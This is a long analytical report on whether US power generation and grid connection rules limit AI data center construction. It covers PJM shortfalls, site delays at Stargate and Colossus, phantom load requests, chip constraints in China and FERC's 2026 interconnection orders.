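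Brooks and colleagues, writing for four environmental groups, argue that NERC holds supply to a stricter standard than demand. NERC counts data centers once their owners have committed enough for grid planning to begin, but counts power plants only once they have signed connection agreements. When Brooks and colleagues added the plants still under study and discounted them for the usual rate of cancellation, most of the shortfalls in 2030 disappeared. They also note that NERC ignores imports without firm contracts, such as the 13 GW that MISO drew from its neighbors during a severe winter storm in 2021.

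These are good objections for much of the country. But imports would help PJM very little, because its links to neighboring regions can carry less than 2 percent of its generating capacity. Brooks and colleagues' doubts about demand are weaker. They point out that utilities expect about 90 GW of new data centers by 2030, while the investment bank TD Cowen thought chip supply would allow only 65 GW. But TD Cowen made that estimate in May 2024, and Epoch AI has since counted enough AI chips worldwide to draw 30 GW by the end of 2025.

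Evidence from later in 2026 is consistent with a shortage that is still a few years away. NERC found no high-risk region for the summer, which analysts called a reprieve rather than a fix (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). Robb said in November that this winter's resource outlook had also improved, although demand is rising in 21 of the 23 regions (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). New York's grid operator expects the state to be short by 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*).

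The outlook for PJM is worse. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, compared with the one day in ten years it plans for.

Gramlich doubts that widespread blackouts will be the first result, because utilities don't generally connect customers they can't reliably serve. Data centers would instead have to wait for a connection or accept one that the utility can interrupt.

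### Too little generation or too little delivery

The case that power will hold AI back has two versions. The stronger one is that the country has too few power plants to supply AI at peak hours. The weaker one is that enough electricity exists, or soon could, but connection queues and limited capacity on power lines and pipelines keep it from reaching data centers.

CSIS makes the stronger claim that the country has effectively no spare capacity. The maximum output of American power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. But planners care about effective capacity, the part of that output they can count on when demand peaks. PJM counts 84 percent of maximum output for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. Replacing one gigawatt of coal therefore takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS finds that American effective capacity has stagnated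 since 2010 and may have fallen. It concludes that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a gigawatt of new effective capacity in the same region.

A rough calculation from CSIS's figures suggests that new power supply could fall short of demand from data centers. The 30 to 70 GW of planned gas plants could be relied on for 23 to 55 GW at peak demand. Five more years of solar at the record 2024 rate would add 20 GW, and nuclear restarts and upgrades about 5 GW. The total is 48 to 80 GW, while CSIS cites a forecast of over 80 GW of new data centers by 2030. Batteries would add to the supply, but plant closures would reduce it, and Gramlich attributes about half of all demand growth to other users, such as factories and electric vehicles. However, these figures date from 2025 and exclude the on-site plants that developers have ordered since.

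Works in Progress makes the weaker claim, citing capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. Crowded transmission lines also keep cheap power from reaching customers. Together with other grid inefficiencies, this congestion cost Americans $11.5 billion in 2023. On every American grid, the power plants waiting to connect have more combined capacity than the region's peak demand.

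The plants waiting to connect to the grid are weaker evidence than they look, because most haven't been built. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Even so, a slow queue can cause a generation shortage. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress reports that the bill would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue had connected.

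Fuel is another delivery problem, because many gas plants buy pipeline service that the supplier can interrupt, and they may get no gas in a cold spell, when homes need it too. CSIS nonetheless called access to gas a nonissue in 2025. NERC calculates that new gas plants in six fast-growing regions could burn 6 to 11 billion cubic feet on a peak winter day, while approved pipeline projects would bring only 5 billion cubic feet a day to states outside the Gulf Coast. In November, NERC warned that limits on pipelines and power lines could cause shortages this winter in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

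Much of the disagreement is about which hours matter. CSIS is right that PJM has little spare capacity at the winter peak, and Works in Progress is right that most grids have plenty at other times. In PJM, a data center that requires firm service faces a shortage of generation, while one that can shut down or run its own generators for a few dozen hours a year mostly faces a shortage of delivery capacity.

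If delivery is the problem, new rules could help a lot without any new turbines. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast-track queue and letting plants connect before their grid upgrades are finished, provided they switch off when lines are full. Texas already connects plants this way by default, and projects get through its queue faster than any other. Splitting a training run across several locations would also help, because developers could use sites that already have grid connections.

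If generation is the problem, connecting data centers faster only makes the shortage come sooner. The region needs new plants, or old ones that stay open longer. Keeping coal plants running helps because new capacity can then add to the supply instead of replacing them, but 70 percent of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old. Foreign investors could pay for new plants, though they would join the same queue for turbines. Distributed training could move some demand to regions with more spare capacity, such as the Southwest, where NERC expects a reserve margin of 36 percent in 2030 against a target of 12 percent. California has a similar surplus, yet CSIS finds that developers are building little there, because state rules on permits and land use make new power plants hard to build.

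A generation shortage looks most likely in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia, and CSIS expects Virginia to remain the country's largest data center market. Many data centers cluster in Northern Virginia to be near fiber networks and users, so splitting training runs across sites wouldn't move them. Connecting data centers to the grid faster would help least in PJM unless new power plants were added too.

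## Whether power is what slows the buildout now

Power shortages have delayed some American data centers, but they haven't yet slowed the growth of the largest ones. Across the industry, a quarter to a half of planned capacity seems to miss its announced date. Along with power shortages, late equipment, inexperienced builders and local opposition cause many of these delays. Chips and memory are scarce too, and in China they clearly limit the buildout more than power does.

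### How fast the largest sites grew

In September 2024 the largest AI data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest now, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten months.

The next computing record may take longer. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections, no site passes Colossus 2 until October 2027, when Google DeepMind's Goodnight campus reaches 2 million H100 equivalents. Meta's Hyperion campus would have 3.7 million in January 2028, but doubling every seven months would require about 6.5 million by then. New projects are unlikely to break the record sooner, because a site that does so in mid-2027 would already have to be under construction. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers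 only 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so it may omit a site that will do so.

Even if the pause is real, developers may be choosing several large sites over one enormous one for reasons other than power. Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were each due to reach about a million H100 equivalents by November 2026.

Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. It dates the start from permits or satellite images of land clearing, and the finish from the first evidence that total facility power has reached 1 GW. Some of these dates are projections, and power estimates based on rooftop cooling equipment can be wrong by up to a factor of two. Colossus 2 fits the finding. Epoch AI's timeline for the site begins in February 2025 with no chips running, and shows 280,000 H100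 equivalents that October and 560,000 in April 2026.

Two years is much less than the five-year median wait for a new power plant to connect to the grid, which supports the optimists' claim that developers find power in other ways. But the two years are counted only from the start of construction. A developer who spent three years looking for power before clearing any land would still have a short build time, and one who never found power wouldn't appear in the data. SemiAnalysis's Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) note in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the whole process, starting with buying the land, can take more than four years.

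### OpenAI's Stargate sites

Stargate is the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The partners don't disclose their timelines, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), so outsiders have to compare scattered company statements with permits and satellite images. These suggest that the first site is well advanced, but most of the others are running late or have barely started.

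Abilene is the furthest along. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 130,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, about half of what Epoch expected there by November. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that OpenAI decided not to expand the site. But Epoch AI lists an Abilene expansion for Microsoft, due to open in late 2027, so OpenAI's decision doesn't seem to have ended construction there.

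OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, had no chips running in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected the first 310,000 H100 equivalents in January 2027. The developers started building long before they had permission for most of the power. Their first permit allowed 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas then paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months. In November it approved 2,582 MW for the site, as Thomas (2026) reports in Cleanview's newsletter.

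Estimates for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that switched from turbines to fuel cells, have changed repeatedly. It was originally scheduled to operate in late 2026, but on June 10, 2026, Oracle told investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. About a week later, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that first power would come in 2029. The state land office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered a full review of alternative routes. Yet by September, other analysts at the same firm expected gas in April or May 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents there in late 2028, more than four times the present record. Any single forecast for this site deserves little weight, since specialists who read every filing moved a date by two years in three months.

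Oracle also delayed several other OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED. The sites in Michigan, Wisconsin, Ohio and Milam County, Texas, had no chips running when Epoch AI last checked them in February or March 2026.

### How much planned capacity is late

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks energy projects, found that 26 percent of the data center capacity expected worldwide in 2025 was late. It predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity expected in 2026 would also be late. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW for 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction early that year. The other 11 GW had been announced but not started, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

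Other counts are similar or worse. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) reports that over half of projects faced delays in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the satellite analysis firm SynMax found possible delays at about 40 percent of American AI sites due in 2026. Major projects are likely to finish more than three months late, according to SynMax, though the companies deny it. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, describes a July report from Currence that gives a range of 30 to 50 percent. The Currence totals are identical to Sightline's, including the 777 projects tracked, so the report isn't independent evidence.

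Data center capacity could still grow rapidly despite delays on this scale. Latitude Media reported that the 16 GW due in 2026 was nearly triple what developers had built in 2025. If half of it were late, the remaining 8 GW would exceed the 2025 total. Sightline had also found only nine outright cancellations.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim that half of 2026 capacity is in trouble. They say trackers like Sightline's count announcements at face value and miss real construction, since the top two hyperscalers alone are building more than 5 GW. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for sites hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for colocation sites, where customers rent space.

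They are probably right that Sightline's list misses some construction. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 while chips became about 1.4 times as efficient, so the power needed to run it roughly doubled, from about 14 GW to 30 GW. Sightline's figures imply that developers built less than 6 GW of large new sites that year. Some of the new chips went into smaller or older buildings, but the difference is too large for those buildings to account for all of it.

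However, a stable forecast is weak evidence that projects are on time, because SemiAnalysis had already assumed that many developers would miss their dates, and it puts speculative projects in 2028 or later. Sightline measures delays against the dates developers announce, while SemiAnalysis reports them against its own expectations, so both can be right. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts and keeps much of its method private.

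Developers and analysts give many reasons for delays. Sightline cites power, equipment shortages and local opposition, and Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds a lack of skilled labor. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced three cases in detail:

| Site | Original promise | Outcome | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | about 25 MW by then | late deliveries, slow installation of cooling and electrical equipment |
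| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | missed | permits, weather, construction problems, redesign for new Nvidia chips |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | operating in the last quarter of 2026 | estimates range from 2027 to 2029 | air permits, gas pipeline route, local opposition |

Energy supply was the main problem only at Project Jupiter. In New Jersey, the builder planned to finish its first 50 MW in four months but took 10 or 11. That is still fast for the industry, so an overly optimistic schedule accounts for much of the delay.

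Three cases are too few to show how common each cause is. They also understate the grid's effect, because developers usually go elsewhere or never start when a connection takes seven to ten years, as it does in several metropolitan areas. A quarter of the projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed how they would get power.

### Why connection requests exaggerate demand

In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large loads, nearly five times Texas's record demand. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of that total. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of it as "phantom" data centers that nobody is likely to build. That would leave about 46 GW of credible data center requests, more than half of the state's peak demand.

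Duplicate requests are one reason for the excess. A company that wants a single 1 GW campus may ask four utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first. Each utility then records 1 GW of new demand, for a total of 4 GW. Landowners and inexperienced developers also file requests before they have a customer, money or equipment, because land with a grid connection can be sold or leased at a good price.

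Press releases cause similar errors. One Texas project, Data City, was announced as a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. Another, Cloudburst, was planned to open 50 MW of its 1.2 GW campus in 2026, but some public trackers counted the whole 1.2 GW as due that year.

Texas now asks applicants to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept curtailment. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these requirements have begun to slow speculative filings. But the fee is tiny compared with the $30 billion cost of a gigawatt site, and data center requests in Texas still grew about 2.5-fold between October 2025 and April 2026.

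Large-load requests nationwide were estimated at over 1,000 GW in June 2026, double the December estimate. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw only about 30 GW, so chip makers couldn't come close to filling these sites in the next few years. Estimates based on planned capacity need the same caution. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that 191 GW of planned data centers face new risk after the November midterm elections, but much of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

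Phantom requests cast more doubt on the pessimists' figures for total demand than on their argument about delay, because grid planners have to spend time on a speculative request before they can dismiss it, and real projects wait behind it.

### Chips and memory as rival constraints

If power were the binding constraint, finished chips would be waiting for electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late-2025 podcast interview that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close enough to power. This is good evidence of a shortage at one of the largest buyers, although the shortage was of buildings as well as electricity. No company publishes how many of its chips are idle for lack of power.

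The rapid growth in chip sales suggests that the stockpile of unused chips is manageable. Buyers who couldn't use their chips would have good reason to order fewer, though some might keep buying to hold their place in the queue.

Sometimes the delay comes from the chips rather than from power. Core Scientific had to redesign its Denton facility when problems with Nvidia's GB200 forced changes to the chip system. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is in an area where about a quarter of the server racks are reportedly empty.

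Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI output with demand. It measures output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Its supply estimate covers all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. It calculates how many tokens these chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights are public.

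The calculation treats each request in two stages. In the first, the chips read the whole prompt at once, so their computing speed sets the pace. In the second, they write the answer one token at a time, and for every token they must fetch the model's parameters and the stored context from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, usually sets the pace here. The time for each stage is roughly

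stage time = the longer of (computing time, time to move data)

Epoch AI adjusted the model to match 111 real test runs. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second with prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length coding agents can easily reach.

Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so demand was nearly tripling relative to supply each year. If every prompt were short, supply would be five times the highest demand estimate, but demand would still catch up in about a year and a half. If most prompts were long, there might already be a shortage.

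The demand figures are rough. Epoch AI based them on the tokens Google processes and on how heavily engineers at a few companies use AI, and it doesn't know how large the models processing those tokens are. If smaller models can do much of the work, the same chips will process more tokens.

This finding doesn't prove there is a power shortage, though some read it that way. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that every chip sold is running, so demand would outgrow supply even if all of them had electricity. More power would let idle chips run, but after that it would increase output only if manufacturers could make more chips and memory.

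Finance could also become the limit, although Epoch AI considers it unlikely to be the immediate one.

### What China shows

China has abundant electricity, so it offers a partial test of what happens when power isn't scarce. A Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably among the country's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

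Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat each could remove. The four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 MW of IT power, and three of them appeared to be running. They then used Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag, to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Their 90 percent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

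Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, partly because it is a larger site and partly because its chips do more work per watt. Horinger uses 170 MW of IT power. New Carlisle, the world's largest site by power, has 1,037 MW, so Colossus 2 has at most about six times Horinger's power, and its chips must do at least 2.3 times as much work per watt. A site with New Carlisle's power and Horinger's chips would have less than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

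Huawei couldn't easily fill many such sites. The 907,000 910C chips it had sold by March 2026 are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, which would fall well short of Colossus 2. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes the same shortage from the buyers' side. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028.

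Construction at Horinger wasn't especially fast either. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building opened 20 months later. The campus took almost three years to reach 170 MW, longer than the fastest American developers take to reach a gigawatt.

Z.ai's Horinger data center may have the power for a gigawatt of computing, but it probably doesn't have the chips yet. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer has finished the 1 GW site, which uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. Those chips need about 1.5 kW of IT power each, so it would take roughly 670,000 of them to use a gigawatt of IT power. That is nearly three-quarters of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. Z.ai runs clusters of about 10,000 chips. Cottier and Bye's search of China's main data center regions found only two other sites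 likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

China's experience shows that plentiful electricity doesn't produce a large AI industry without good chips. It is much weaker evidence about the United States, where companies can buy the best chips and may therefore run short of power before they run short of chips. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China might overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters the chip-printing technology that ASML now controls and American power shortages get worse.

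### How earlier forecasts did

In a 2024 study of AI scaling, Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit growth before chips did. It's too early to judge that claim. Epoch expected training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, so their continued growth in 2026 doesn't count against it. Several of the study's more specific forecasts are easier to check.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
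|---|---|
| 2024: American AI data centers will have about 30 GW in 2030 | Too low. They had 15–22 GW at the end of 2025, while the forecast's growth rate implied about 6.5 GW |
| 2024: campuses of 1–5 GW are likely possible by 2030 | Right, and early. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in 2026 |
| 2024: campuses above 3 GW will probably need the grid | Looking doubtful. Developers plan several on-site plants larger than 2.5 GW |
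| Late 2025: Colossus 2 will have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026 | About 20 percent too high as of November |

The 30 GW forecast was too low because of how Epoch AI derived it. Epoch AI started with about 40 GW for all American data centers and assumed growth of 15 percent a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and banks. That gave 90 GW in 2030, of which it set aside 60 GW for ordinary computing, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI called its growth estimate conservative and warned that cloud companies might give AI a larger share, but it still expected a rapid expansion with gas or solar to take three to five years. Some developers have since installed their own gas plants in much less time.

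Epoch AI's December 2025 article on America's power problem shows that its researchers have become more optimistic. CSIS claimed in 2025 that electricity was the most acute constraint on American computing. That matches the experience of many developers waiting for a grid connection, but the world's AI computing power tripled that year, and most of the chips went to the United States.

Epoch AI's late-2025 forecast for Colossus 2 erred in the other direction, overestimating how quickly the site would fill with working chips. That was the only thing Epoch AI had to predict, because satellite images and permits had already shown what the owner was building there.

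## How far federal rules can speed up grid connections

Federal regulators can shorten the studies that come before a grid connection and let data centers connect before every upgrade is finished. They have much less control over the years it takes to build power lines and power plants. The most ambitious reform so far would cut PJM's studies from two years to one, and a decision on it is unlikely before March 2027.

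### Who decides what

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. Each grid operator files a tariff, a rulebook of prices and terms. FERC must ensure that the tariff is "just and reasonable" and doesn't discriminate unfairly between customers. States regulate retail sales, including most sales to data centers, and decide which companies may make them. State and local governments decide where data centers, power plants and most power lines may go.

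A new data center needs decisions from both federal and state governments. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over studies of how a large load would affect the transmission system, because those studies determine which upgrades customers pay for through federally regulated rates. It left retail service and siting to the states and didn't settle who controls the rest of the connection process. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site and connects to a line above 69 kilovolts.

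FERC's rules don't apply everywhere. FERC doesn't regulate power sales within ERCOT, so Texas can largely write its own rules. Utilities in most of the Southeast and much of the West don't belong to a regional grid operator, so FERC's orders to grid operators don't cover them.

### How a data center gets connected

The steps vary by region. In PJM, they are roughly as follows:

1. **Request.** The developer applies to the local utility that owns the power lines. PJM (2026) has no queue of its own for large loads and learns about them from the companies that will supply them.
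2. **Study.** The utility models how the new load would affect nearby lines and substations, and lists the upgrades it would need. PJM's tariff has no study rules specific to large loads. FERC considers 60 to 90 days a timely study.
3. **Regional planning.** PJM checks that the utility's local upgrades won't harm the wider grid, and plans larger upgrades itself. It also reviews large-load requests once a year for its demand forecast. Twelve utilities presented requests in September 2026 for the 2027 forecast.
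4. **Construction.** The utility gets state approval for any new lines, orders transformers and other equipment, and builds the upgrades.
5. **Connection.** The data center starts drawing power, often much less than its full request at first.

The company supplying the data center must also secure enough generating capacity. New power plants go through a separate PJM process with an application, three rounds of study and a final agreement. The reactor developer Oklo said missing one round would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

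Construction usually takes longer than the studies. If studies account for two years of a seven-year wait in Northern Virginia, halving the study time still leaves a six-year wait. A developer could save more time with interim service, which lets a data center connect before its upgrades are finished if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. A site that connected right after a one-year study could open after one year instead of seven, though it wouldn't have guaranteed power until the upgrades were done.

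The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already offers a version of this. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that supplies large loads for up to seven years when the grid has spare capacity. SPP also has a separate process for power plants that serve only a nearby large load, no more than two substations away. Its customers must pay study deposits of at least $100,000 and provide a way to disconnect the data center remotely.

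### From the Energy Department's request to the June orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. His proposal included studying data centers and power plants together. Suppose a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW power plant want to connect at neighboring substations. Separate studies may find that the lines can't bring in enough power for the data center or carry away the plant's output. A joint study would show that most of the power can flow directly from one to the other. The data center would still need backup power, or an agreement to cut its use, when the plant breaks down.

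FERC began a rulemaking and reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments but decided that a traditional rule would take too long, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On June 18, 2026, it instead ordered each of the six grid operators it regulates (PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators for California, New York and New England) to justify its tariff or propose changes.

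Under the Federal Power Act, FERC can replace a tariff only after finding it unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC made a preliminary finding of this kind in its June orders. Grid operators had 60 days to respond and could ask for up to 90 more. FERC also gave them 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation for large loads.

The orders called for faster and clearer studies, new services for data centers that can cut their electricity use, and rules for generators at or near large loads. They also called for operators to explain how they would keep upgrade costs from falling on other customers. A group of electricity cooperatives told FERC that about 10 GW of growth, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or 4 percent of the cost of a $30 billion, one-gigawatt data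 center. Developers could afford this, but regulators still have to decide how much each party must pay.

Issuing six separate orders let FERC account for regional differences, but it also meant waiting for six sets of proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) cites analysts who thought this approach would protect FERC, at least for a while, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) notes that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. FERC can still impose its own solution, and Commissioner David LaCerte said it would if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

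On the same day, FERC set terms for data centers in PJM that share a grid connection with a power plant. These data centers can use interim service while the grid operator completes upgrades, or reserve a fixed amount of grid power on a firm or non-firm basis. For example, a 1 GW data center with an 800 MW plant might reserve 200 MW from the grid. The grid would then need upgrades for only 200 MW, as long as the data center could cut its use when its own plant failed.

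### Why FERC rejected most of PJM's plan

PJM was already working on a plan for data centers that didn't bring their own power. Its members had debated 12 proposals in 2025, but none won a supermajority, according to PJM's *Planning*. In January 2026 PJM's board chose "connect and manage", which would let new data centers connect before there was enough generation for them. During a shortage, PJM would in some circumstances cut their power before paying other customers to use less. Data centers could avoid this by bringing enough new generation to match their demand.

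FERC rejected most of the resulting proposal on October 9, including the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, it did so because cutting off large loads that lack matching generation intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. Under such a plan, two identical data centers on the same line could get different service because only one had paid for a new power plant.

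In June, FERC supported interruptible service by telling grid operators to offer new transmission services to customers willing to limit their use. Rejecting PJM's plan didn't contradict that support, since the plan would have imposed cuts on some customers because the region lacked generation. *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (SEJ, 2026) notes that the decision left such cuts largely to the states. FERC did approve changes to how PJM tracks and manages large users, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026).

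The rejection is a serious setback for PJM because its territory covers all or part of 13 states. Texas needed only one law to let ERCOT cut off new data centers during a power shortage. If PJM can't get the same authority from FERC, it may need similar laws or retail contracts state by state. Without them, it has less reason to let data centers connect before new power plants open.

### The November filings and what comes next

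Five of the six operators had proposed tariff changes by November 19, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). The main filings arrived on November 16, when the longest extension FERC had offered would have expired. PJM proposed the broadest changes, while others focused on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

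PJM's Fast Energization proposal (2026) would study new power plants and large loads in a single review and reduce the projected time from two years to one. Developers would get quick initial results and then, earlier than they do now, have to put up money and show that their projects were ready. This should remove some speculative requests before they slow down other projects. PJM would also offer interim service and show states which upgrades data centers had caused, so that states could charge the data centers for them.

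John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the plan, which the article's headline calls a "mega queue", would slow both power plants and data centers. If a power plant drops out of a combined review, the resulting restudies could delay data centers as well as other plants. Earlier financial commitments would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

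PJM's one-year target is also at least four times the 60 to 90 days that FERC described as timely for studying a large load. The two periods may not cover exactly the same work, since PJM would study generators as well, but FERC could reasonably ask why a data center with a simple connection should wait a year.

The next dates are:

- **Mid-January 2027:** comments on PJM's plan close, if FERC agrees to the 60 days PJM requested.
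- **March 1, 2027:** PJM hopes to begin an emergency purchase of generating capacity.
- **About March 16, 2027:** FERC rules on Fast Energization, if it meets PJM's request for an order within 120 days.

Even if FERC approves the plan on time, PJM would still have to run the first review. If that began in mid-2027 and took a year, developers could sign agreements in mid-2028. Power plants have typically taken about 21 months from agreement to operation, based on the difference between the 34-month and 55-month medians in Works in Progress. This estimate is rough because the medians cover different groups of plants, but it would mean the first plants open around spring 2030.

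There isn't yet much evidence that earlier reforms have shortened the wait to connect power plants to the grid. The trade group Advanced Energy United found that grid operators had made significant progress in carrying out the reforms, but it found no evidence that they were processing requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

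### Emergency purchases and fast tracks

In PJM's main capacity auctions, power plants commit in advance to be available when the region needs them. The auction for June 2027 to May 2028 fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM needed, and the one for the following year about 6.8 GW short. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states had called in January 2026 for a special purchase of new capacity, with prices guaranteed for 15 years. They wanted PJM to charge the cost to electricity suppliers serving new data centers that hadn't secured their own capacity or agreed to be cut off.

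PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30. FERC accepted most of the plan the day before but had concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, so PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM filed a revised plan on October 29 (PJM, 2026). The dispute over who should pay has delayed the purchase by about five months.

PJM may also buy much less than planned. Analysts at the bank Jefferies think the amount could fall to 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would remove 91 percent of the shortfall without building anything. Some of the demand cut from the forecasts was probably never real, but some data centers may have been delayed or moved elsewhere, and utilities have a reason to forecast cautiously if higher forecasts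 mean higher charges.

New capacity could help from June 2028 only if developers finish it within 15 months after the purchase opens. Batteries and upgrades to existing plants might meet that date, but a new gas plant almost certainly couldn't unless its developer already had turbines and permits.

FERC has also let grid operators study some power plants ahead of others. PJM's newest fast track, which took effect in July 2026, is open to up to ten large plants a year for two years. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* that each plant must provide at least 250 MW and be able to open within three years. If all 20 places go to plants that get built, the track would add at least 5 GW, with the first plants opening by about mid-2029.

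PJM chose 51 projects totaling about 11.8 GW in an earlier, one-time round in 2025. MISO's fast-tracked plants could add more than 20 GW by summer 2030. Together, these three programs account for about 37 GW, far more than any other federal measure. However, a fast track changes the order in which projects are studied. It adds supply only if the selected plants open earlier than they otherwise would, and it doesn't speed up turbine deliveries.

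### Emergency orders, loans, permits and federal land

The Energy Department can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department has repeatedly renewed orders for plants whose owners planned to close them. Its 2025 orders covered plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado with a combined capacity of about 4.3 GW. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in June that it was again keeping the Indiana coal plants open.

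These orders work immediately, but they only preserve old supply. Old plants also break down, as the Colorado unit did less than two weeks before its order arrived. A developer planning a data center for 2029 can't rely on a plant whose permission to run may expire in three months.

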